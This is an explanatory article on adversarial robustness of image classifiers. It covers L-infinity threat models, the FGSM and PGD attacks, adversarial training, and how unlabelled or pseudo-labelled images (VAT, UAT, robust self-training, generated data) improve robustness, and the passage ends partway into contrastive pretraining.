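# Adversarial training without labels, and how far weak attacks can be trusted to measure it

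## What does adversarial robustness mean, and where do labels enter?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier can identify almost every picture in a test set correctly, yet get most of them wrong after changes that a person would barely notice. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which an algorithm alters each training image to provoke a mistake and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. This normally requires a person to label every image with its correct class. Because labelled images cost much more than unlabelled ones, researchers have looked for training methods that need few labels or none. The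 robustness of the resulting models is hard to measure because the result depends on the attack, the method the tester chooses for altering the images.

### Small changes, and a limit on them

An adversarial example is an input altered, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda and tested it on GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. The network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the figure. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the pattern, which looks like noise, from the network itself. It changed each pixel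 value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

The stated limit belongs to the threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the network. For images the usual limit is the L-infinity ball of radius ε around the original image $x$:

$$N_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The L-infinity norm of a change is the size of its largest entry, so the formula limits how far each pixel value may move but not how many may move. A colour image stores three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255. A radius of ε = 8/255 therefore lets each number rise or fall by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 100, for example, may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs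 in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

The radius must be small enough that the correct answer is the same throughout the ball. Otherwise, a changed prediction might be correct. The L-infinity ball is only one choice of threat model. Rotating or shifting a picture can also cause errors, and these changes usually lie far outside the ball. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites work in which adversarially trained models resisted mainly the type of attack used in their training. Robustness under one threat model is therefore weak evidence of robustness under another.

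A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute anything from them. Without the weights, a black-box attacker often has to build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope they work on the real one.

### Adversarial risk, and why a test only bounds it

The ordinary error rate of a classifier $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, its natural risk, is the average over images $x$ and labels $y$ of a loss $\ell$ that equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Adversarial risk replaces each image by the worst one within reach before taking the average:

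$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(y, f_\theta(x'))\right]$$

The supremum, sup, is the largest value the loss takes in the ball. With this loss, it is 1 if the classifier gets any image in the ball wrong. True robust accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier is right on the whole ball, is one minus the adversarial risk.

The average is easy to estimate from a test set, but the supremum is hard to compute. With whole-number pixel values and a radius of 8 levels, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which gives 17 to the power of 3,072 candidate images, a number 3,780 digits long. The loss also doesn't have a single peak to climb. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* lists three ways to deal with the inner problem. Combinatorial optimisation solves it exactly, but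 the problem is NP-hard and the exact methods are practical only for fairly small networks. Convex relaxation replaces the network with a simpler object and gives a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, though often a loose one. Local search along gradients takes little compute and gives a lower bound, and almost every robustness figure in this field comes from it.

The risk measured under an attack is a lower bound on the adversarial risk over the same test set, because the attack returns one image $g(x)$ from each ball, and the loss at that image cannot exceed the largest loss in the ball. The accuracy measured under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The two accuracies are equal only if the attack finds a mistake in every ball that contains one. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against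 Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary testing, where the test loss is an unbiased estimate that becomes more precise with more test images. Under attack, the bias always makes the model look more robust than it is, and a larger test set does not remove it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give an extreme case in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An earlier paper had claimed 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, with pixel values between 0 and 1, after testing with only a one-step attack. An attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey at any radius above 0.5, and no classifier can then do better than guessing, so the 70% reflected the weakness of the attack.

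So a high score can mean either that few adversarial examples exist or that the attack missed them, for instance because of gradient masking, where the network's gradients mislead the search. Testers make a miss less likely by using stronger attacks such as AutoAttack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes AutoAttack, which runs four complementary attacks with fixed settings and counts the worst result for each image.

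### How the attacks work

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Unlike the 0-or-1 loss above, cross-entropy changes smoothly and so has a useful gradient. A gradient attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises.

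The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step. Close to $x$, the loss is roughly linear: a change $\delta$ raises it by about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the $i$-th pixel value. Each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others, so the sum is largest when every pixel value moves the full distance in the direction of its own gradient's sign:

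$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the large effect of such faint changes this way, as thousands of tiny contributions adding up. The step is exactly the worst case for logistic regression, which is a linear model, and an approximation for a deep network, though often close enough to fool it. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier in the ordinary way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

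Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Where a value has moved more than ε from the original, set it back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
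4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{N_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

PGD can follow a curved loss where FGSM overshoots, but it can still stop at a local peak. To test how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

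### Adversarial training and its two uses of the label

Mądry and colleagues wrote supervised adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the attacker chooses the change $\delta$ and the trainer chooses the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each batch of labelled images, the algorithm runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem implies that this update lowers the min-max objective if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

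How training searches for the worst change matters. In Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier MNIST experiments, a network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. Training with random noise of the same size lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that FGSM is too weak to train with at large radii, because the network overfits to the narrow range of examples FGSM produces and shows no resistance to PGD.

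The label $y$ does two jobs here. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) separates them by writing the weight update on its own line; with $\delta_i^*$ for the change that the attack found for image $i$, $N$ for the batch size and η for the learning rate, it is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i^*), y_i)$$

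The label $y_i$ appears in the loss as the answer towards which the update pushes the network. The change $\delta_i^*$ also depends on the label, because the attack found it by pushing the network away from $y_i$. Without labels, neither the attack nor the update has an answer to work from.

The label of a perturbed image carries no new information. The algorithm copies it from the clean original, on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter the right answer. Adversarial training adds to ordinary training the requirement that the output stay the same across the ball of allowed perturbations around each image, and one can state that requirement without knowing the correct output.

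### The part of the risk that needs no label

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, turn this intuition into an inequality. Take an image $x$ with label $y$ and any $x'$ in the ball. If the classifier is wrong on $x'$, then either it was already wrong on $x$, or it was right on $x$ and its answer changed on the way to $x'$. For the 0-or-1 loss this means

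$$\ell(y, f_\theta(x')) \le \ell(y, f_\theta(x)) + \ell(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $x'$. Taking the supremum over the ball and then the average over the data gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta) \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell(y, f_\theta(x))}_{\text{natural risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x} \sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))}_{\text{smoothness loss}}$$

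The smoothness loss compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on nearby images. It doesn't use the label $y$, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate it. They are also enough to train a network to lower it, once a differentiable measure of disagreement replaces the 0-or-1 loss. The attack now searches for the nearby image on which the output differs most from the output on the original.

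The inequality is a relaxation of an exact result. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proved that for two-class problems, robust error equals natural error plus boundary error, the share of images that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary. Boundary error still requires labels, because it includes only correctly classified images. Counting all images near the boundary removes that requirement, but the misclassified ones are then counted twice, since natural error already includes them, and the equality becomes an inequality. The excess is at most the natural error, so the bound is fairly tight for an accurate classifier.

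A low smoothness loss around a misclassified image only makes the wrong answer stable. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats this objection against TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on their result, because TRADES trains the classifier to give similar outputs for an image and its adversarial copy whether or not it classifies the image correctly. The smoothness loss also can't be used alone, since a classifier that gives every image the same answer brings it to zero, a failure known as collapse. Zhang and colleagues construct a toy problem in which the most accurate classifier has a natural error of 0 and a robust error of 1, while a constant classifier has an error of one half on both measures. The second term of the TRADES training loss already contained no label, though Zhang and colleagues computed it only on labelled images.

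The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD in 2017 shows how much of the risk is smoothness loss in a real model. It is a historical example, which TRADES had overtaken by 2019. All the attacks below use ε = 8/255. The last figure comes from Uesato and colleagues, who retested the released network in 2019 with an attack called MultiTargeted. This attack runs a separate PGD search towards every wrong class and keeps the most damaging result.

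| Attack | What the attacker has | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained in the ordinary way | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independent copy trained adversarially | 64.2% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| MultiTargeted | the network itself | 44.5% |

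Every row is an upper bound on the network's true accuracy under attack, which is unknown. The second row alone would make the network look almost immune. Going by the 20-step figure, the network misclassifies about 13% of clean images and at least 54% of images under attack. The difference, about 41 percentage points, is made up of images it classified correctly before they were perturbed. The smoothness loss covers this part of the error, which is about three times the natural risk.

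Uesato and colleagues add that the same network reached nearly 100% adversarial accuracy on its training images. Its predictions were stable around those images, but the stability did not carry over to new ones. Training on more images might fix that, and they need no labels for this term.

### Three meanings of "without labels"

Papers in this area use words like "unsupervised" for three different arrangements, and two of them still need labels to produce a classifier.

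One is semi-supervised. The network learns the classes from a small labelled set and stability from a much larger unlabelled one. Uesato and colleagues call their method Unsupervised Adversarial Training, but "with few labels" would be the accurate description, since its main CIFAR-10 experiment used 4,000 labelled images and up to 32,000 unlabelled ones.

Label-free pretraining goes further and uses no labels to train the network. This network is an encoder, which turns an image into a vector of features (an embedding) instead of predicting a class. Researchers train it adversarially, then freeze it and fit a linear classifier on its features using labelled images. This last step may use every label in the dataset.

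One can also finetune a pretrained encoder so that its embedding of a perturbed image stays close to its embedding of the clean one. This finetuning needs no labels, though the original training may have used labels or captions. Robust accuracy is the share of answers that match the labels, so measuring it requires labelled images even for a model trained without them.

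## Can unlabelled images make a classifier with few labels robust?

A network that has learned to classify small photographs from a few thousand labelled images can learn most of its robustness from unlabelled ones. Two groups reported this independently in 2019. Uesato and colleagues derived the smoothness loss, and Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues published *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Both groups drew on an older training loss designed for ordinary accuracy.

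### Virtual adversarial training

That older loss comes from virtual adversarial training (VAT), which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and described fully in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). They had few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, so they wanted the network to give similar answers to similar images. What it learned from a labelled image would then carry over to unlabelled images nearby.

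A classifier's output is a probability distribution over the classes, written $p_\theta(\cdot|x)$. VAT measures how far the output moves with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a network's output on two classes moves from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23. The VAT loss for an image $x$ is the divergence between the output on $x$ and the output after the most disruptive small change $r^*$:

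$$D_{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot|x+r^*)\big), \qquad r^* = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} D_{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|x) \,\|\, p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|x+r)\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current weights that the update treats as constant, and the limit applies to the straight-line length of the change (the L2 norm), not to its largest entry. The loss uses the network's own current output in place of the label $y$, which is why Miyato and colleagues called the method "virtual". Training minimises the usual cross-entropy on the labelled images plus the average of this loss over all images.

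FGSM cannot find $r^*$ because the divergence has its minimum value of zero at the unperturbed image, so its gradient there is zero. Miyato and colleagues used the curvature instead. Close to the image, the divergence is roughly $\frac{1}{2} r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and it rises fastest along the leading eigenvector of $H$. Power iteration finds that vector by starting from a random direction, then repeatedly multiplying by $H$ and rescaling. Each multiplication needs only the gradient at a point very close to the image, so the algorithm never computes $H$.

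One multiplication turned out to be enough, so VAT nudges the image by a millionth of a unit in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and moves the image the full distance ε along that gradient.

A small network trained with VAT on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, with the rest unlabelled, misclassified 14.87% of clean test images. The same network trained against random changes of limited size misclassified 18.56%. Searching for a damaging direction, rather than choosing one at random, therefore improved accuracy even on clean images.

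### Online targets, and an attack that needs a hard label

The first version of Uesato and colleagues' Unsupervised Adversarial Training (UAT) is UAT-OT (online targets). It keeps VAT's loss and moves it to the L-infinity ball:

$$\mathcal{L}^{OT}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} D_{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)$$

This is a differentiable stand-in for the smoothness loss. The targets are "online" because the output on the clean image changes during training. The main difference from VAT is that the search takes ten PGD steps instead of one.

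PGD also meets a zero gradient if it starts at the clean image. Zhang and colleagues had avoided this in TRADES by starting the search from a random point nearby. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the attack could then raise the divergence by making the network more confident in its original classification. For example, the network might give "cat" a probability of 80% on the clean image and 85% at the random starting point. The divergence grows as the probability moves away from 80% in either direction, so the gradient would lead towards 95% "cat".

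They therefore used a hard label for the attack. The algorithm treats the network's most probable class on the clean image as the correct label and runs PGD to push that class's score below the highest score among the other classes. This attack always tries to change the network's current prediction, and it gave better results in their experiments. The training loss is still the KL divergence.

### Collapse

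The KL loss allows collapse, because a CIFAR-10 network that assigns 10% probability to each class on every image has zero loss under any attack.

When Uesato and colleagues let the update change the network's output on the clean image as well as on the attacked one, and gave the unlabelled images no pseudo-labels, the network drifted to uniform predictions on the unlabelled images. Its training accuracy was high, but its test accuracy was close to chance even on unmodified images. The same loss worked well on labelled images, where cross-entropy keeps the clean output near the right answer.

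Training can reduce the disagreement between the clean and attacked outputs by moving either one towards the other. Only moving the attacked output towards the clean one is useful, and holding $\hat\theta$ fixed restricts the update to that. The update then no longer pulls the clean output towards a constant, but the model can still collapse, since a constant output has zero loss.

It is unclear how general the problem is. Uesato and colleagues say that they examined it less carefully than their main results and that it might be specific to their set-up. Carmon and colleagues tried a similar loss with and without a fixed target and found no difference in the final network. But they were also training on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, which may have been enough to prevent the problem.

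They also tried the usual remedy in semi-supervised learning, a penalty on uncertain outputs, which should discourage uniform predictions, but it made the results worse. They tested with PGD at ε = 8/255, using 40 steps and five random restarts, settings they had tuned to lower their own best model's accuracy as much as possible. A smaller network's accuracy under this attack fell from 53.6% without the penalty to 15.4% at the penalty's highest weight, and its clean accuracy fell from 81.5% to 19.1%. The network may have learned to confidently assign one class to every unlabelled image, which would keep both the penalty and the consistency loss low.

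### Fixed targets, UAT++ and robust self-training

The alternative is to give each unlabelled image an answer before robust training begins. In UAT-FT (fixed targets), one network first trains in the ordinary way on the labelled images. It then assigns a pseudo-label $\hat y(x)$ to every unlabelled image, and a new network trains adversarially on these with cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}^{FT}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} -\log p_\theta\big(\hat y(x) \,|\, x'\big)$$

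This is supervised adversarial training with some machine-made labels. It relies on ordinary accuracy taking far fewer labels than robust accuracy, so a classifier that is accurate but not robust can label images for training a robust one. Collapse to a constant output is no longer a trivial solution, because that output would not match most of the pseudo-labels.

UAT++ combines the two losses as $\mathcal{L}^{FT} + \lambda \mathcal{L}^{OT}$, with λ = 5, and applies them to both labelled and unlabelled images. The labelled images keep their true labels. To save time, the KL term reuses the adversarial example that PGD found for the cross-entropy term.

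Carmon and colleagues arrived at nearly the same procedure under the name robust self-training. They also train an ordinary classifier and use it to pseudo-label the unlabelled images, but they then train the final network with the TRADES loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y|x) + \beta \max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)$$

They set β, which trades accuracy against stability, to 6, as Zhang and colleagues had. (Zhang and colleagues' paper writes the two distributions in the opposite order, but their published code follows this formula.) UAT-FT trains the network to predict the label on the attacked image, while TRADES trains it to predict the label on the clean image and applies only the KL term to the attacked image. The TRADES update may also change the clean output, but the cross-entropy term pulls that output toward the label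 on every image, including pseudo-labelled ones.

According to *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), robust self-training helps because the robust network learns to copy the ordinary classifier's answers over more of the data while keeping them stable. In a small regression problem, robust self-training gave lower ordinary and robust error than robust training on the labelled data alone.

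### How close the few-label models came

Uesato and colleagues tested the idea by hiding labels from existing datasets. On CIFAR-10 they kept 4,000 labels and treated another 32,000 training images as unlabelled. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, they kept 1,000 labels and used 60,000 unlabelled images. A network trained on the same images with all their labels gives an upper bound on how much the hidden labels could add.

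The table gives accuracy under 20-step FGSM, at ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.01 for SVHN. The rounded entries are calculated from the differences Uesato and colleagues report.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images alone | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| With unlabelled images, VAT | about 39% | about 81% |
| With unlabelled images, UAT-OT | about 45% | about 83% |
| With unlabelled images, UAT++ | 54.1% | 84.4% |
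| Same images, all labelled | 55.5% | 86.2% |

UAT++ came within 1.4 points of full labelling on CIFAR-10 and within 1.8 points on SVHN. This is impressive, but it falls short of the abstract's figure of over 95% of the improvement that the labels would have brought. On CIFAR-10, UAT++ adds 21.6 points and full labelling adds 23.0, so the share is 94%. On SVHN it is 91%. The higher percentages in the body of the paper, 97.6% and 97.9%, are close to the result of dividing the final accuracies instead of the gains.

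Robustness falls as labels become scarcer. With the same 32,000 unlabelled images, accuracy under 20-step FGSM fell to 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000.

VAT and UAT-OT minimise the same kind of loss, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of the training attack. VAT originally searches in the L2 ball, but for this test Uesato and colleagues replaced that search with one FGSM step of size ε. UAT-OT, which uses a ten-step search, beat this version of VAT by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1.6 on SVHN. The SVHN radius is less than a third as large, which may make the error from taking a single step smaller.

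These figures are upper bounds from a fairly weak attack. Uesato and colleagues report results from the stronger MultiTargeted attack only for later models, which they trained with all the CIFAR-10 labels plus images from the web. The gap between 32.5% and 54.1% is unlikely to be an artefact of the attack, though a difference of one or two points between losses could be.

### What the pseudo-labels contribute

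Carmon and colleagues kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. They pseudo-labelled the added images with a classifier that was 96.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. The right-hand column below gives accuracy under their tuned 40-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Tuned PGD |
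|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no unlabelled images | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| KL term alone on the unlabelled images | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, no attack in training | 96.4% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues trained the first network, which is slightly larger than the others. The last row shows that unlabelled images do not improve robustness unless training also includes attacks.

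The methods in the two middle rows both apply the KL loss to the unlabelled images. They differ only in that robust self-training adds a cross-entropy term on the pseudo-labels, which raises accuracy under attack by six points. Carmon and colleagues concluded from this that fixing the pseudo-labels in advance matters. They suggest that the pseudo-labels may have been accurate enough for the network to learn from them directly, or that a network under robust training may never become accurate enough for its own predictions to be good targets.

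The drop in accuracy from clean images to attacked ones shows where the six points came from. It is 27.2 points for robust self-training, 26.7 for the KL term alone, and 29.5 for TRADES without unlabelled images. The unlabelled images therefore made the network more stable by about the same amount with or without pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels added accuracy on clean images, which carried over to attacked ones.

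On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with true labels, measuring accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 4/255, 100 steps and ten restarts. Training on the 73,000 labelled images of the core training set gave 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and giving those images their true labels raised it only to 86.4%.

Carmon and colleagues also used randomised smoothing to get accuracy figures that no stronger attack can lower. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees, up to a small statistical error, that no change to the image within a certain radius can alter the answer. For this, they trained against random noise instead of PGD. At an L-infinity radius of 2/255, the unlabelled images raised guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 63.8%. That radius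 is only a quarter of the usual one, but the five-point gain there can't be the product of a weak attack.

### Half the pseudo-labels wrong

Uesato and colleagues measured how much the robust network inherits the base classifier's mistakes. They split 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images into halves and trained base classifiers on 500 to 20,000 images from one half, with error rates falling from 48% to 7%. Each base classifier then pseudo-labelled 16,000 images in the other half, and the remaining 4,000 images in that half kept their true labels.

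Robust accuracy under 20-step FGSM barely changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. With 48% of them wrong, UAT-FT still beat the best baseline without unlabelled images by 6.3 points. When the experimenters flipped labels at random instead, the margin at the highest noise level was 8.0 points. The 6.3-point margin is more relevant because a real base classifier's errors follow patterns that a network can learn. Ordinary training suffered far more from such errors, losing about 0.78 points of clean accuracy for each additional percentage point of wrong labels.

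Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the purpose of the unlabelled images, which is to teach the network not to change its answer when the pixels shift slightly. They argue that this is the lesson adversarial training lacks examples for. If the base classifier calls a picture of a deer a horse, UAT-FT trains the network to answer "horse" throughout the ball around the picture. The network still learns to keep its answer stable, even though the label is wrong. UAT-OT uses no pseudo-labels, so it cannot suffer from bad ones.

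The subtraction above supports part of this account. Stability improved without any pseudo-labels in Carmon and colleagues' experiment too. But good pseudo-labels also raised clean accuracy there, so their quality still matters after the easy gain in stability.

### A model in which the labels provably don't matter

Both groups proved a version of the result for an artificial problem that Schmidt and colleagues had introduced to show that robustness needs more data. Each label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its data point is $x = y\theta^* + z$, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions and $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The classes therefore form two round clouds centred on opposite sides of the origin.

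If σ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, one labelled point is enough for a clean error below 1%. Robustness requires more labelled points. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d / \log d$ of them to resist L-infinity changes of size ε, and that about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ are enough.

The theorem of Uesato and colleagues says that all but one of those labels are unnecessary. With one labelled point and

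$$m \ge c\,\epsilon^2 \sqrt d$$

unlabelled points, for a fixed constant $c$, a version of UAT-FT has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. The algorithm takes the direction of the single labelled point, pseudo-labels every other point by which side it falls on, and averages the points after multiplying each by its pseudo-label $\hat y_i$. Substituting the definition of $x_i$ gives

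$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat y_i x_i = \Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat y_i y_i\Big)\,\theta^* + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat y_i z_i$$

The term in brackets is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. It equals 0.98 if 99% are correct and 0.5 if 75% are. Wrong pseudo-labels shorten the useful part of the average but don't change its direction, and a linear classifier depends only on direction. The last term is noise, which shrinks relative to the rest as $m$ grows.

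An attacker who moves every coordinate by ε can shift the score of a linear classifier with unit direction $w$ by at most $\epsilon\sqrt d$. The classifier is robust once $w$ aligns with $\theta^*$ closely enough that typical scores exceed this amount by a margin. In high dimensions, a direction estimated from one point is mostly noise. It can separate clean points, but its margin is too small for robustness, and averaging over many pseudo-labelled points makes the margin large enough. The proof is harder because each pseudo-label depends on the noise in its own point, so the noise terms no longer average like independent Gaussians. Uesato and colleagues therefore bound the sum of these terms for every possible assignment of signs at once.

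Carmon and colleagues proved a similar theorem and extended it to unlabelled data that is partly irrelevant. If only a fraction α of the unlabelled points comes from the two clouds and the rest is noise, self-training still works but needs about $1/\alpha^2$ times as many unlabelled points.

The model is much simpler than photographs. It has two classes and a linear classifier, and the same direction gives both accuracy and robustness. Carmon and colleagues cite other artificial problems in which accuracy and robustness conflict, or in which computation may be the obstacle, and unlabelled data has no proven benefit in those problems. The shortage of labels is also an effect of very high dimensions. Suppose one label is enough for clean accuracy. For 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and ε = 0.25, Carmon and colleagues' version of Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound is then less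 than one labelled point, so it does not establish a shortage. The theorem shows how pseudo-labels can be good enough, but the evidence that they are good enough for images comes from the experiments.

### From web images to generated ones

People chose CIFAR-10's images to fit its ten classes, so hiding the labels still leaves images that fit. Unlabelled images from the web fit less well. Uesato and colleagues tested such images by keeping 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and drawing the 32,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images. UAT++ reached 48.6% accuracy under 20-step FGSM, 5.5 points less than with CIFAR-10's own images but 16.2 points more than TRADES trained on the labelled images alone.

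Carmon and colleagues mixed random web images into their 500,000 unlabelled images in varying proportions. When 80% of the images were relevant, the robustness gain under tuned PGD was close to that with only relevant images, and it almost vanished when none were relevant. Using 100,000 images instead of 500,000 still gave about half the gain.

However, both groups filtered these images from the web collection using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's labelled training images. Carmon and colleagues report that 8,000 labels were enough to match fully supervised training under tuned PGD, and they note that this count excludes the labels used to train the filter. They doubt that a weaker filter would have changed the results much. Still, the web experiments with few labels used more human labelling than their reported label counts include.

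The collection also held little more than 500,000 relevant pictures, by Carmon and colleagues' estimate. Later work used generated images, especially from diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise step by step. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) follow a 2023 recipe. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 itself generates 1 million, 20 million or 50 million new images, and a classifier trains with the TRADES loss on both real and generated images. They test the classifier with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

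They say this is probably the most effective remedy so far for robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images declines late in training while the training loss keeps falling. Carmon and colleagues had already found in 2019 that their networks overfitted in this way when trained on the labelled images alone, but not when they added the 500,000 unlabelled images.

Generated images need targets too. A classifier can pseudo-label them afterwards, as in robust self-training, or the generator can make each image for a chosen class. The diffusion model that Huang and colleagues use takes a class as input, so its training required labels. This line of work has moved away from the few-label problem. Researchers now start from a fully labelled dataset and measure how much more robust the classifier becomes with extra images.

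Huang and colleagues train the classifier, as well as predicting the class, to make its internal features on an attacked image resemble those that the frozen diffusion model computes from a slightly noisy copy of the original. They report that this consistently raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet.

AutoAttack is now the common way to measure robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it, holds 98 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 published between 2018 and 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). The 2019 figures of 54.1% and 62.5% came from weaker attacks, so they aren't comparable with leaderboard scores.

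More generated images have not solved the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined how robustness under AutoAttack grows with network size and the amount of synthetic data. When the synthetic images are good, network size and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate. The study estimates by extrapolation that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take an impractical amount of compute, although its estimate of the human level is based on only three people.

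## Can robust features be learned with no labels at all?

The few-label methods all start from some labelled images, because a pseudo-label must specify a class. Contrastive pretraining doesn't use classes at all. On CIFAR-10, the best encoders trained this way resist attack about as well as a network from ordinary supervised adversarial training, though turning an encoder into a classifier still requires labels. Most of the methods date from 2020 to 2023, and their results are now historical.

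### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to recognise an image after random editing. Most of this research builds on SimCLR, a method from 2020, which works as follows:

1. Take a batch of unlabelled images and make two altered copies, or views, of each by random cropping, flipping and changes of colour. These edits are called augmentations.
2. Pass every view through the encoder and then through a small extra network, the projector, which produces a shorter vector $z$.
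3. Compare each view's vector with that of the other view of the same image (its positive, $z^+$) and with those of all views of other images (its negatives, $z_k^-$).
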